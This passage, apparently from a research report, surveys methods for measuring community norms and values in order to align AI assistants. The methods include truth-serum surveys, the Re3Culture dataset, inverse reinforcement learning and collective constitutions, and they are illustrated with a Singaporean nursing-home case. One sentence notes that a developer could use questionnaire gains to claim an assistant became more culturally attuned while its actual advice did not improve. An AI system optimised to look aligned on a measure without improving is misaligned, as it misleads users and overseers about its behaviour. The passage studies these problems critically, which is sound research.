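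Those who disapprove lose points, but honesty is still their best strategy given what they believe. They expect 80% of the group to share their view, well above the average prediction of 69%, so they have reason to expect a positive score. Claiming to approve would seem worse, because they expect only 20% to give that answer. The rule works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so each side expects its own view to be more common than the whole group predicts. Prelec's proof that honesty is the best reply when everyone else is honest requires a large group whose members all reason this way.

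*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the rule by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items did not exist, so anyone who claimed to recognize one of those was guessing or lying. The rule heavily penalized such claims, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. This is encouraging, but people have little to lose by being truthful about brand names, and a small payment may not persuade someone to admit to an opinion that could shame their family.

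| Method | What respondents report | What earns money |
|---|---|---|
| Krupka-Weber game | How appropriate an action is | Matching the most common rating |
| Two-step method | Their own view and a guess about others' views | An accurate guess |
| Bayesian truth serum | Their own view and a prediction for each answer | A view more common than the group predicted, and an accurate prediction |

The methods can reward opposite answers. If most members of a group accepted nursing homes but each believed the others disapproved, the Krupka-Weber game would pay them for rating nursing homes inappropriate. The truth serum would reward those who said they accepted them.

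### Focal points, stereotypes and embarrassment

A matching game has many possible solutions. For example, respondents could all win by ticking the first box every time. They need a focal point, an answer that stands out to everyone, but it may not come from a norm. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral rating because it would have been an obvious focal point. They also argue that if respondents had been matching on something other than norms, their ratings would not have changed so sensibly from one action to the next.

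Almost everyone rated the equal split as very appropriate, but only a minority of deciders chose it. This suggests that respondents weren't just reporting what they would do themselves or what they expected others to do. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in a paper also titled *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, tested whether having a stake in the outcome biases the ratings. They compared ratings from deciders, recipients and uninvolved people, and found no real difference. This is relevant to the hospital's plan to interview both parents and children, though a few dollars in a laboratory strain people's judgment much less than a parent's care does.

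Stereotypes are harder to rule out. A Singaporean who is trying to match other Singaporeans may pick the answer from television dramas, where good children never use nursing homes, because everyone knows that answer. Krupka, Weber and Rachel Croson found that foreign-born students in the United States gave different ratings when they tried to match Americans than when they tried to match people from their home country. The differences were consistent with known norms about tipping and punctuality. This shows that people can distinguish two sets of norms, but students relying on well-informed stereotypes would give the same ratings. A builder can reduce the problem by recruiting only members of the group and by describing cases too specific for a stock answer. Collecting private views separately would also show where they differ from the ratings.

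Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, mainly affects questions about private views. Bursztyn and colleagues tested for it with a list experiment in their national survey. Some men saw a list of policy positions and reported only how many they supported. Others did the same with a list that also included the statement about women's work. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who support that statement, without revealing any individual's opinion. Averages of 2.1 and 2.9, for example, would imply 80% support. The survey's actual estimate was also 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly, so embarrassment does not seem to explain the result. The hospital could hide its question about nursing homes in the same way, but it would need many more informants than for an interview study, because the method yields only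 an average for the whole sample.

### Which judgments an assistant should follow

Training an assistant only on perceived-community judgments may help keep a mistaken belief alive. Suppose thousands of Singaporeans ask about nursing homes, and the assistant accurately warns each of them that relatives tend to expect home care. Some of them then keep their parents at home without voicing their doubts, which gives their neighbours more evidence that people expect home care. The survey used to train the assistant could therefore help preserve a norm that few people want, even if it measured expectations accurately.

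Training an assistant only on personal judgments causes a different problem. An aunt who privately accepts nursing homes may still criticise her niece for using one because she thinks the rest of the family expects her to. An assistant that had learned only what people privately approve of would leave the niece unprepared for the criticism.

It seems best to record both people's own views and what they think their community's views are, as the Re3Culture dataset does, so that the assistant can tell the user when the two differ. The Saudi results suggest that such information can change what people do, but it has to come from a recent survey of the right group on the right question.

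Correcting a mistaken belief can also do harm, because people sometimes overestimate support for a useful norm. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Xiao, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players in a dictator game learned what earlier players had done, what earlier players thought one should do, or both. When one message suggested generosity and the other selfishness, only the message about behaviour affected the players' choices. If an assistant told Singaporeans that most people believe they should visit their parents every week but few do, some might visit less often. A survey of norms can't determine which facts about other people an assistant should volunteer, so its builder has to decide.

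The builder would also have to repeat the survey, because successfully correcting people's expectations changes them. In Riyadh they changed only partly. Months after seeing that almost nine in ten men in the room supported women working, participants still guessed that only 57% of their neighbours did.

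## Judgments about concrete cases, and observed behaviour

An informant who rates Mei's use of a nursing home "somewhat inappropriate" has judged one action that the researchers picked. The rating doesn't show what the informant would advise Mei to do instead, or why. The hospital in Singapore could find out by asking members to respond to a whole case in their own words. It could also skip the questions and observe what families do.

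### How Re3Culture collected judgments on cases

Yao and colleagues took the first approach for Re3Culture, a dataset of judgments from people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They screened candidates on seven indicators: nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, length of residence, main language, family background, and the culture the person identifies with. From those who passed, they chose people of different ages, genders and regions (in Singapore, ethnic groups instead of regions). Everyone also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which probably excluded some of the oldest Singaporeans, whose care the families are deciding about.

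The paper's summary reports more than 700 participants, but its detailed count lists 924, including 342 for Singapore. Not all of them judged cases. The dataset contains 6,402 case judgments, and the participants who judged cases made an average of 12.7 each, which implies that about 500 people did so, about 170 of them in Singapore.

Each judgment took five steps:

1. The participant chose a topic, such as family and kinship, and a narrower subtopic, such as respect for elders and obedience to parents.
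2. They wrote three to five principles about how people in their culture should behave in that area, and ranked them.
3. They chose a question and rated it from 1 to 5 on how much it involved values important in their culture, how differently other cultures would answer it, and how realistic it was. If any rating was below 4, they had to choose another question.
4. From a menu of about a dozen values, they picked the ones that mattered to the answer, added any that were missing, and ranked them.
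5. They wrote an answer that followed the ranking and listed one to three responses to avoid.

They did the last two steps twice, first for what their community expects and then for what they personally think.

Suppose the question is whether to move a father who can no longer live alone but refuses to leave his flat. From the dataset's list of values, one member might rank "fulfilling responsibility to care for dependents" above "respecting people's choices about their own life" and advise moving him in with his daughter. Another might reverse the two and advise a daily helper. The hospital would learn what each member recommends and which ranking of values the recommendation depends on.

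Letting members choose the cases keeps researchers from deciding alone what matters. Members of all four communities most often chose questions about family, education, work and personal life choices. The differences between communities were small. Singaporeans chose religion about 2.1 percentage points more often than the four-country average, and Chinese participants chose family about 1.3 points more often. But participants had to choose a new subtopic each time, which spread out their choices, so these shares are a weak measure of how much each community cares about a subject.

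The freedom to choose also means that each question gets few answers. Participants in Singapore made 1,874 judgments across 1,133 questions, and no more than three people answered any question in any community. Re3Culture can therefore show which values tend to come first across hundreds of cases, but not what share of Singaporeans would accept a particular nursing-home placement. It also can't be used to estimate a consensus key, which requires many people to answer the same questions. The hospital would do better to let members propose the cases and then ask everyone about the same 20 or 30.

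### Differences within communities, and simulated members

Yao and colleagues also tested how much a community's average depends on whose answers it includes. Their main comparison used a 21-item questionnaire rather than the cases. The questionnaire measures ten broad values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition, security and self-direction (independent thought and action). They subtracted each person's overall average from that person's ten scores, so the results show which values the person puts above others, regardless of how strongly they tend to agree in general. They measured the distance between two groups as the average gap between their scores on the ten values.

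On answers scored from 0 to 5, demographic groups within a community differed by 0.306 and communities differed by 0.354. A builder who interviewed only young women in Singapore could misjudge Singaporean values almost as badly as one who interviewed Koreans. But the within-community figure looks large partly because all four communities are in Asia and three share a Confucian history. A comparison with Sweden or Egypt would probably have shown a bigger difference between communities. Averages for small groups also vary more by chance, which increases the measured difference between them. Taras and colleagues found that sex and age explained very little of the variation in work values, so the result may not hold for other values.

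Language models were poor substitutes for community members. Yao and colleagues had models, including several versions of GPT-5, models developed in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and models they had trained on existing cultural datasets, answer as members of each community. Telling a model which culture to represent, or giving it a participant's demographic profile, brought its questionnaire answers closer to those of real members, but the answers of a random subset of real members were still closer.

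The simulated members varied less than real ones. They resembled adults under 45 more than older adults, and in Singapore they resembled the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities more than smaller groups such as Eurasians. Their answers were also closer to what members believed their community valued than to what members valued themselves. A simulated 70-year-old would probably repeat what older Singaporeans are supposed to want, and the hospital would miss views like those of the widow who turned down her children's invitation. Part of the reduced variation may come from the set-up, because each simulated person answered only once, at a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer.

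### How little a questionnaire predicts about a case

Because the same people filled in the questionnaire and judged cases, Yao and colleagues could check whether the questionnaire answers predict the judgments. They had GPT-5.4 assign each value a participant ranked to one of Schwartz's ten values. Then they counted how often a participant's questionnaire answers also placed their first choice for a case above the other values they had chosen for it.

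For example, an informant might rank caring for a dependent father first, followed by his right to choose and the family's finances. These correspond roughly to benevolence, self-direction and security. If her questionnaire scores for the three are 4.5, 4.0 and 5.0, the questionnaire correctly puts benevolence above self-direction but wrongly puts it below security, so it gets one of the two comparisons right.

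Over the whole dataset, predictions based on a participant's own questionnaire were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The questionnaires helped a little, since predictions based on another participant's questionnaire were less accurate, especially if that person's values were very different. But knowing that someone prizes tradition in general told the researchers almost nothing about what that person would put first in a given case.

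The 53% figure probably understates the true connection. The test compares only values that the informant already considered relevant, so those values may have similar questionnaire scores. The questionnaire is also a rough measure, with only 21 items for ten values, and GPT-5.4 had to assign each value to a single heading even when two seemed to fit. Even if better measurement raised the figure to 65%, a hospital relying on the questionnaire would get about a third of the orderings wrong.

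Priorities also changed with the topic. In cases about law, rights and social justice, conformity received 20.1% of the weight and self-direction 15.3%, compared with 11.5% and 36.1% in cases about personal life choices. Some of this difference comes from the questions, because a question about choosing a career will bring up freedom whoever answers it. Even so, a builder who used a single profile of "Singaporean values" would give the wrong emphasis in one of the two areas.

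Yao and colleagues also compared how pairs of people ranked values. The rankings were most alike when both people came from the same community and had answered about the same topic. They differed more between communities, and still more between topics, even within one community. However, the values people could choose from depended on the question, so people who answered about the same topic had similar lists.

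Improvement on a questionnaire does not guarantee improvement on cases. Asking models to play a member of the culture brought some of them closer to people's answers on a second questionnaire, based on Hofstede's work, but did not consistently bring them closer on the cases. A developer could therefore use questionnaire results to report that its assistant had become more Singaporean, even if its advice to a worried daughter was no closer to what Singaporeans would say.

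### Why a preferred reply is weak evidence of values

Developers often train assistants on people's preferences. People choose the reply they like best from two or more, and the model learns to produce replies of that kind. If Singaporeans did the choosing, the model might seem likely to learn Singaporean values.

Yao and colleagues tested this assumption with PRISM, an earlier dataset in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to language models, rated the replies and explained their ratings. They took conversations about values or controversial subjects from 200 of these people. GPT-5.4 then labelled the reasons people gave in the 775 conversations whose feedback it could classify.

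| Reason for preferring a reply | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluent writing | 17.4% |
| Several viewpoints | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the person's values | 11.4% |

People could give more than one reason. Even on subjects where values should matter most, few mentioned them.

Yao and colleagues divided the conversations into four groups by how much the values expressed in the two replies differed. From the most similar replies to the most different, the share of conversations that mentioned values was 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%. They emphasize that the share doesn't rise steadily, though one would expect values to come up more often when the replies differed more. But these percentages amount to roughly 11, 30, 27 and 20 conversations, too few to be sure of the pattern.

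People's stated reasons for a choice may not be their real ones. A son who hopes to hear that a nursing home is acceptable may prefer the reply that tells him so and call it "helpful". Values could therefore influence far more than 11.4% of choices. Even so, preference data would still be poor evidence of norms, because a developer can't tell which choices reflected values and which reflected clearer writing.

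A person's final answer can be ambiguous too. One question in Re3Culture was whether neighbours should press one another to keep air-conditioning at 25°C in a heatwave. Two Singaporeans said in almost the same words that they should not. One had ranked educating people with facts first and using resources wisely second, while the other had put people's freedom to choose first and keeping participation voluntary second. If the power grid were about to fail, the first person might well change their answer and the second might not. Yao and colleagues picked out such pairs as illustrations and don't report how common they are.

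The same could happen with the nursing home. Two members might advise moving the father, one because he keeps falling and the other because he has said he doesn't want to be a burden. If he then says he would prefer to stay, only the first member's reason still holds. An assistant trained only on "yes, move him" would have no basis for treating the new case differently.

Ranked values are meant to supply that basis, but the evidence that they do is mixed. A language model judged 95.3% of the written answers consistent with their writers' ranked values. A high figure was almost guaranteed, because human reviewers had already sent back answers that did not follow the ranking. When Yao and colleagues swapped the top two values and left the answer unchanged, the model still judged 84.5% consistent. About four in five answers must therefore have fitted either order, so the order often added little.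 The hospital might learn more by asking each informant, "What would have to be different for you to give the opposite advice?"

The reviewers' rules also make the case judgments a poor measure of how often members' private opinions differ from what they think their community expects. Reviewers flagged anyone whose personal and community answers were very similar in at least 60% of cases, and rejected the work above 80%. This discourages copying, but a member who really does share the community's expectations would have had to find differences to avoid rejection. The two-step surveys described earlier are better suited to measuring how often the two differ.

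### Where language models shaped the human data

People wrote every answer in Re3Culture, but models influenced what they answered and how the researchers analysed it.

| Stage | What the models did | How this could distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Removed those that facts could settle or that seemed unrealistic | Drops cases that a model misunderstands |
| Looking for cultural differences | Answered as members of various cultures, and a question stayed only if the answers differed | Keeps stereotyped contrasts and drops real ones that models don't know about |
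| Building the menu of values | Supplied the statements from which the researchers formed 396 values | Steers members towards considerations that models think of |
| Comparing cases with the questionnaire | Assigned each value to one of Schwartz's ten | Adds errors that weaken the measured connection |

The researchers checked the first step against human labels on 100 questions. The model kept 50, of which 43 required a value judgment, and it wrongly dropped 12 of the 55 that people would have kept.

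The second step is the most worrying, because Yao and colleagues' own results show that simulated members are a narrow and uneven version of real ones. The filter compared the answers for Singapore with those for six other cultures. If the answers about telling a father his diagnosis were similar for Singapore and most of the six, the filter would have removed the question before any Singaporean saw it. Participants could limit the damage by rejecting questions or adding values, but they couldn't restore a question the filter had removed.

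A single hospital doesn't need the automatic sorting that a dataset covering 15 topics in four countries does. Its nurses and social workers could write down the 30 hardest discharge decisions of the past year, change the identifying details, and ask members of the group which ones they recognise from their own lives.

### Inferring a reward from actions

Unlike these methods, which all rely on what people tell a researcher, inverse reinforcement learning starts with what people do. It looks for a reward function, a rule for scoring each situation, that would explain their actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function.

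Suppose a son can spend Sunday either visiting his mother or working a paid shift. If he visits her when the shift pays $100 but works when it pays $200, a visit is apparently worth between $100 and $200 to him. With enough such choices, an observer could estimate how much he values a visit without asking him.

For more complicated behaviour, a computer can search for the reward function by trial and error:

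1. It starts with an arbitrary reward function.
2. It trains an artificial agent to collect as much of that reward as possible.
3. It compares how often the agent and the people end up in each situation.
4. It raises the reward for situations that people reached more often than the agent did, lowers it for those they reached less often, and returns to the second step.

The adjustment for a situation s is proportional to:

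μ<sub>people</sub>(s) − μ<sub>agent</sub>(s)

Here μ is the expected number of visits to the situation. When the two numbers match in every situation, the agent behaves like the people and the search stops.

Learning rewards is attractive because they may apply where the recorded actions don't. If the son's mother changed nursing homes, an agent that copied his movements wouldn't reach her, but one that had learned how much he values seeing her could work out the new route.

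### The cooking-game experiment

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 190 US residents who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to help more.

Participants played an online game in which two chefs on separate sides of a kitchen make onion soup. A soup takes three onions and earns its chef ten points, and a round lasts 60 seconds. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other chef had to walk much further. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two sides, which left less time to make their own soup. The other chef, who was really a computer program, signalled for help whenever it passed that counter empty-handed.

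In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically significant, but people within each group varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. The reported test statistic implies that group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variance in sharing. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues list gender and political leaning as further influences on how people played, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with ethnicity.

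The later rounds suggest that the immediate situation mattered at least as much. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side, and a random half of them received help from the other chef. In the third round, participants returned to the easier side. Those who had received help shared about twice as much as in the first round, while the rest hardly changed. The difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant.

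Oliveira and colleagues learned the rewards from the first round only. They extracted 2,958 occasions on which a participant picked up an onion and took it somewhere, 476 of which ended with sharing. They trained one agent on the Latino participants' actions and one on the White participants'. For comparison, they trained two more agents, one on only the occasions that ended with sharing and one on only those that didn't.

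| Actions used for training | Reward when the other chef has an onion | Reward for onions in one's own pot |
|---|---|---|
| Only those without sharing | 0 | 1 |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Only those with sharing | 1 | 1 |

The learned rewards are in the expected order, and anyone can read from the table what each agent has learned to value, which isn't possible with a language model. The sizes of the rewards are harder to interpret. Latino participants shared 1.7 times as much as White participants, but the learned reward is more than three times as high. The rewards depend on how the researchers scaled them, so they don't show that one group cares three times as much about other people.

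### Did the learned values carry over?

Oliveira and colleagues then applied the learned rewards to six new kitchens without further training. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. For each kitchen, they divided the average reward along a path that ends in sharing by the average reward along a path that ends in cooking. In all six kitchens, this ratio was higher for the agent trained on Latino participants.

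The researchers then tried a different task, in which an agent with a regular income decides at each step whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. They translated the rewards by hand, so "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". The agent trained on Latino participants again gave more often.

Neither result shows that the agents behaved as people would, because no people played the new kitchens or the donation game. Given the assumption that onions stand for money, an agent that receives 0.27 when its neighbour has money will naturally give more than one that receives 0.08. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that Latino and White participants still need to play the donation game. If those participants behaved differently from the agents, the agents would be culturally misaligned.

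Oliveira and colleagues cite a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a game about trusting another person with money. The men played differently when the researcher described the game in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The description had changed the meaning of the act, so a reward learned from one version would have misled an agent in the other. Paying a father's nursing-home bill and handing him cash at Lunar New Year both transfer money from child to parent, but a Singaporean family is unlikely to see them as the same act.

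In a University of Washington press release (2025), Rajesh Rao, the study's senior researcher, expects the approach to scale as the data grow in amount and variety, so that a company could teach a model a culture's values before deploying it there. According to the release, researchers have yet to test the approach with more groups, competing values and more complicated problems. The question about the father involves all three difficulties, whereas the cooking game offered one obvious way to be kind, which took only a few seconds. Participants received the same pay however many soups they made, and Oliveira and colleagues note that the difference between the groups might have changed if sharing had cost money.

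### One behaviour, many explanations

Behaviour alone cannot identify a single reward function. Doubling every reward leaves the best action the same, and a reward of zero in every situation is compatible with any behaviour. Practical methods choose among the candidates by assuming, for example, that people usually but not always take the more rewarding action, so the accuracy of the result depends partly on whether such assumptions are right.

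Different motives can also produce the same act, and this matters more to a builder. The son who visits on Sunday may enjoy his mother's company, feel that he owes it to her, or fear what his sister will say. All three explanations fit his past visits equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what he will do if his sister moves abroad.

In the cooking game, a participant might have shared an onion out of kindness, because the call for help was distracting, or because they guessed that the researchers were studying cooperation. The method could not have distinguished these reasons. It described each moment with 18 numbers, such as the chef's distance from the stove and whether the other chef had an onion. None of them recorded the call for help, so the method could not assign a reward to it. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the best explanation of behaviour using only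 the features that researchers supply, so a missing feature's influence may appear as a reward for something else.

More varied observations narrow the possible explanations. If half the participants had played with a silent partner and shared just as much, the call for help could not have been the reason. The hospital can't run an experiment like this on families, but it could compare children who live near their relatives with those who live far away. If both groups visit equally often, fear of gossip becomes a less likely explanation, though the groups may differ in other ways.

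### Doing something and approving of it

Even a correct reward function would describe what motivates people to act, which they may not approve of. Oliveira and colleagues measured only behaviour, not beliefs or intentions. They warn that a system that learns from a community's behaviour could pick up the community's prejudices, and they suggest filtering what the system learns and does.

Constraints cause a similar error even when no one has a bad motive. If nursing homes in a district were full, nearly every family there would care for its parents at home. Anyone who inferred values from this behaviour without accounting for the waiting list would conclude that these families value home care very highly. Bicchieri's distinction between a common practice and a social norm applies here, because the families might all accept a nursing home if they could get a place.

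People also fall short of standards that they hold sincerely. Suppose the visitor log at a Singaporean nursing home shows that most children come once a month, but most members of the group, when asked about concrete cases, say that a good son or daughter comes every week. An assistant trained on the log would tell a user that monthly visits are fine, while one trained on the answers would say that people expect weekly visits. Each would be partly right, and knowing that most children fall short of the standard would help a daughter who feels that she alone is failing.

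Behaviour is therefore most useful as a check on what people say. If members all told the hospital that no decent family would move a parent who objected, but its discharge records showed such moves every week, the hospital would have reason to ask again with more detailed cases. The records could not serve as the target, because a reward function fitted to where parents went after leaving the ward would describe the wishes of whoever made the decision, and in many families that is not the parent.

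## Having a community write its own principles

In the methods described so far, researchers write the target, using what members said or did. Members can also write it themselves. The usual way to train a model on such a text is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model first learns from replies revised to fit the principles. It then learns from comparisons in which an AI system, instead of a human rater, picks the reply that fits them better. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference ratings leave a model's values unstated, while people can read, cite and argue with a constitution. For example, a family in Singapore could object to a particular sentence about a daughter's duties.

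### From votes to principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to supply the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe five steps:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Its tools could not track race. Only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI could take part, because pilots without this filter had attracted junk answers.
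2. On Polis, an online platform, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants contributed 1,127.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that training could not meet, such as reporting crimes. This left 275 statements.
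4. They kept the statements with the broadest support.
5. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The result was a list of 75 principles.

The rule in step 4 makes it harder for a large group to outvote a small one. Software sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

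score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The cutoff was 0.723. A statement that 86% of each group accepts scores 0.74 and passes, but one that 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one accept scores 0.48 and fails, though nearly 80% of all participants support it. Huang and colleagues chose the cutoff to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not for a theoretical reason. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and kept the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too, because training was more likely to work on a text of similar length.

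*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects an opinion group, but not a minority scattered across both groups. If 5% of each group were caring for a parent at home, a statement could score 0.90 even if none of them voted for it.

The rule also removes subjects that divide people. Huang and colleagues dropped a statement that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The finished constitution takes no position on this conflict, which is the subject of many family arguments about nursing homes.

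### What the public's constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two texts shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than discouraged bad behaviour.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
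|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The two ratings are relative to an existing Claude model, whose score is set at 0. Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and barely so. The public's model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

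On a test of political opinions, the model trained on the public's principles resembled Americans less than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion, in line with the participants' wish for impartiality. People may therefore not want an assistant to express the opinions they hold themselves. A Singaporean aunt who disapproves of nursing homes might still not want a machine to lecture her niece about them, so having people write a charter for an assistant doesn't measure the same thing as surveying their family norms.

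It is less certain that the model followed its constitution. The public's model refused to write a very scary story about death, which fits a public principle about being "least scary", while the other model wrote one. But the researchers had designed such prompts to bring out differences, and they had no direct measure of how well a model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle.

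### Asking what to pay attention to

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) criticizes constitutions of this kind as too vague to guide a reply. For example, one of the public's 75 principles is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." The paper proposes an alternative, moral graph elicitation, which asks people what they would pay attention to in a particular case.

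They define a value more narrowly than usual, as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, provided that paying attention to them is part of living well. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second check expresses a value.

A chatbot conducts the interviews. If a Singaporean woman began by saying "good children don't send their parents away", the chatbot would ask about a choice she had made herself and what she had noticed while making it. It would then write a card for her to correct, which might list signs that her father was lonely, decisions he could still make, and whether he would feel ashamed if his daughter bathed him.

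Next, participants compare cards. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a character moves from one value to another in a given context, such as advising a person in distress, and participants judge whether the character became wiser. If most say yes, an arrow links the first value to the second in the moral graph. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them, then ranks the values. It counts indirect support, so if people find B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, both judgments count in C's favor.

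Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions: one from a Christian girl about having an abortion, one from a parent about a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, or one about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop of contradictory judgments.

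Most participants felt well represented (89.1%), gained respect for the others (75.2%), and said they had learned something about other people's values (70.3%). When shown where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. The method also scored higher on questions about legitimacy than two Polis exercises that Klingefjord and colleagues ran for comparison.

Some of this agreement may come from how GPT-4 wrote the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants were judging a story written to persuade them. The researchers acknowledge they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. A good test would be to show half the participants a story in which the values change in the opposite direction.

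Participants saw a mix of cards and picked the values they thought wise for their chosen question. They picked 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the other two questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalize to new situations. But if a card about homework seems just as suitable for a question about abortion, it may not be much more specific than the principles these researchers criticize.

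They also wanted the method to identify expertise without anyone choosing the experts. "Informed Autonomy", the value most common among participants who had considered or had an abortion, did rise in the ranking as more people took part. This is encouraging for the hospital, because the views of people who have nursed a parent could rise in the same way. However, this is only one value, and it appeared in about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%). The study also didn't train a model on the graph, so it can't show whether such a model gives better advice.

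### Who has the final say

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. They judged replies to prompts rather than editing the document. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four replies to each, explained the ranking, and wrote criteria for a good reply.

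A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate support for the Model Spec, since the model had already learned from human preferences and may have used them to fill gaps in it.

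OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes, some proposed by a researcher and some by a model. Staff then adopted, deferred or rejected them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the updates covered guidelines on generating political content. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, makes people's reasons easier to inspect by releasing a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria drawn from the crowd. Scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that the researchers had held back.

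Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969) to classify these exercises by who holds power. On the lowest rungs, organisers stage participation to justify decisions they have already made. In the middle, which Arnstein called tokenism, they consult people but need not act on the answers. At the top, citizens share or hold the power to decide. OpenAI's exercise belongs in the middle. Anthropic's exercise gave votes more force because a fixed rule turned them into principles, but Anthropic applied those principles only to an experimental model.

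Some Indigenous communities have more control in language technology. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform that a community in Papua New Guinea runs to document its language, Hula. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes that communities write the rules for labelling their speech and the criteria for an acceptable reply, and keep the right to withdraw their recordings. Both papers concern language data, so they are better evidence that a community can govern a dataset than that it can write principles for an assistant's conduct.

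The form of the discussion may also matter. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) recommends yarning, in which a group shares stories without a fixed structure, because Indigenous protocol puts the group before the individual. Cultural consensus theory requires informants to answer separately, so a builder may have to choose between a method that members find natural and one that allows a statistical check.

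For Denmark, Beltoft and colleagues propose that citizens suggest and challenge provisions while a committee of developers and citizens decides. They simulated this with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. Harmful provisions made up at most a tenth of the text in at least 95% of runs, as long as no more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert them.

That robustness depends on assuming that all the developers are honest. When at least 75% of citizens had bad intentions, a committee made up of three-quarters developers still produced a harmless text, while one with a quarter developers typically filled the text with harmful provisions. The safest committee was therefore one in which citizens had little power, which would not reassure a community that distrusts the developer. The simulation also labels every provision as truly harmful or harmless, but in a real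 dispute about ageing parents, members would disagree about which provisions are harmful.

### Adapting open models to particular duties

A community that could change the model itself would not need a company's consent. Varshney (2024), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, argues that companies offering closed models impose their own ideas of right and wrong as if these were universal, much as colonial rulers suppressed the moral traditions of the people they ruled. Even values such as helpfulness and harmlessness are open to dispute, because the same answer may help the Singaporean daughter and harm her father.

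Varshney, a researcher at IBM, bases an alternative on Hindu moral thought. It distinguishes common duties, such as telling the truth, from *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties that depend on a person's position, relationships and circumstances. A doctor may believe in truthfulness but lie to a patient to prevent shock. Varshney wants three kinds of openness to make room for such duties:

- Communities should be able to modify the model.
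- The values should come from the people who will live with the system.
- Those people should be able to express values in forms other than written commands, such as stories, painting and dance.

Cost is also an obstacle, because an open model is useless to a community that can't afford to adapt it. Varshney compares this to the story of Ekalavya, a tribal youth in the *Mahabharata* who teaches himself archery after a royal instructor turns him away. The instructor then demands his right thumb as payment, so Ekalavya can no longer use his skill.

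Varshney proposes low-rank adaptation, which trains a small correction to the model's weights and leaves the originals unchanged. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, a typical correction has about 66,000 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million. Communities would share their corrections in a public library, and a controller would choose which to apply as the conversation changed. A Singaporean assistant might use one set of corrections to explain nursing-home fees and another to help a user whose brothers expect her to give up her job.

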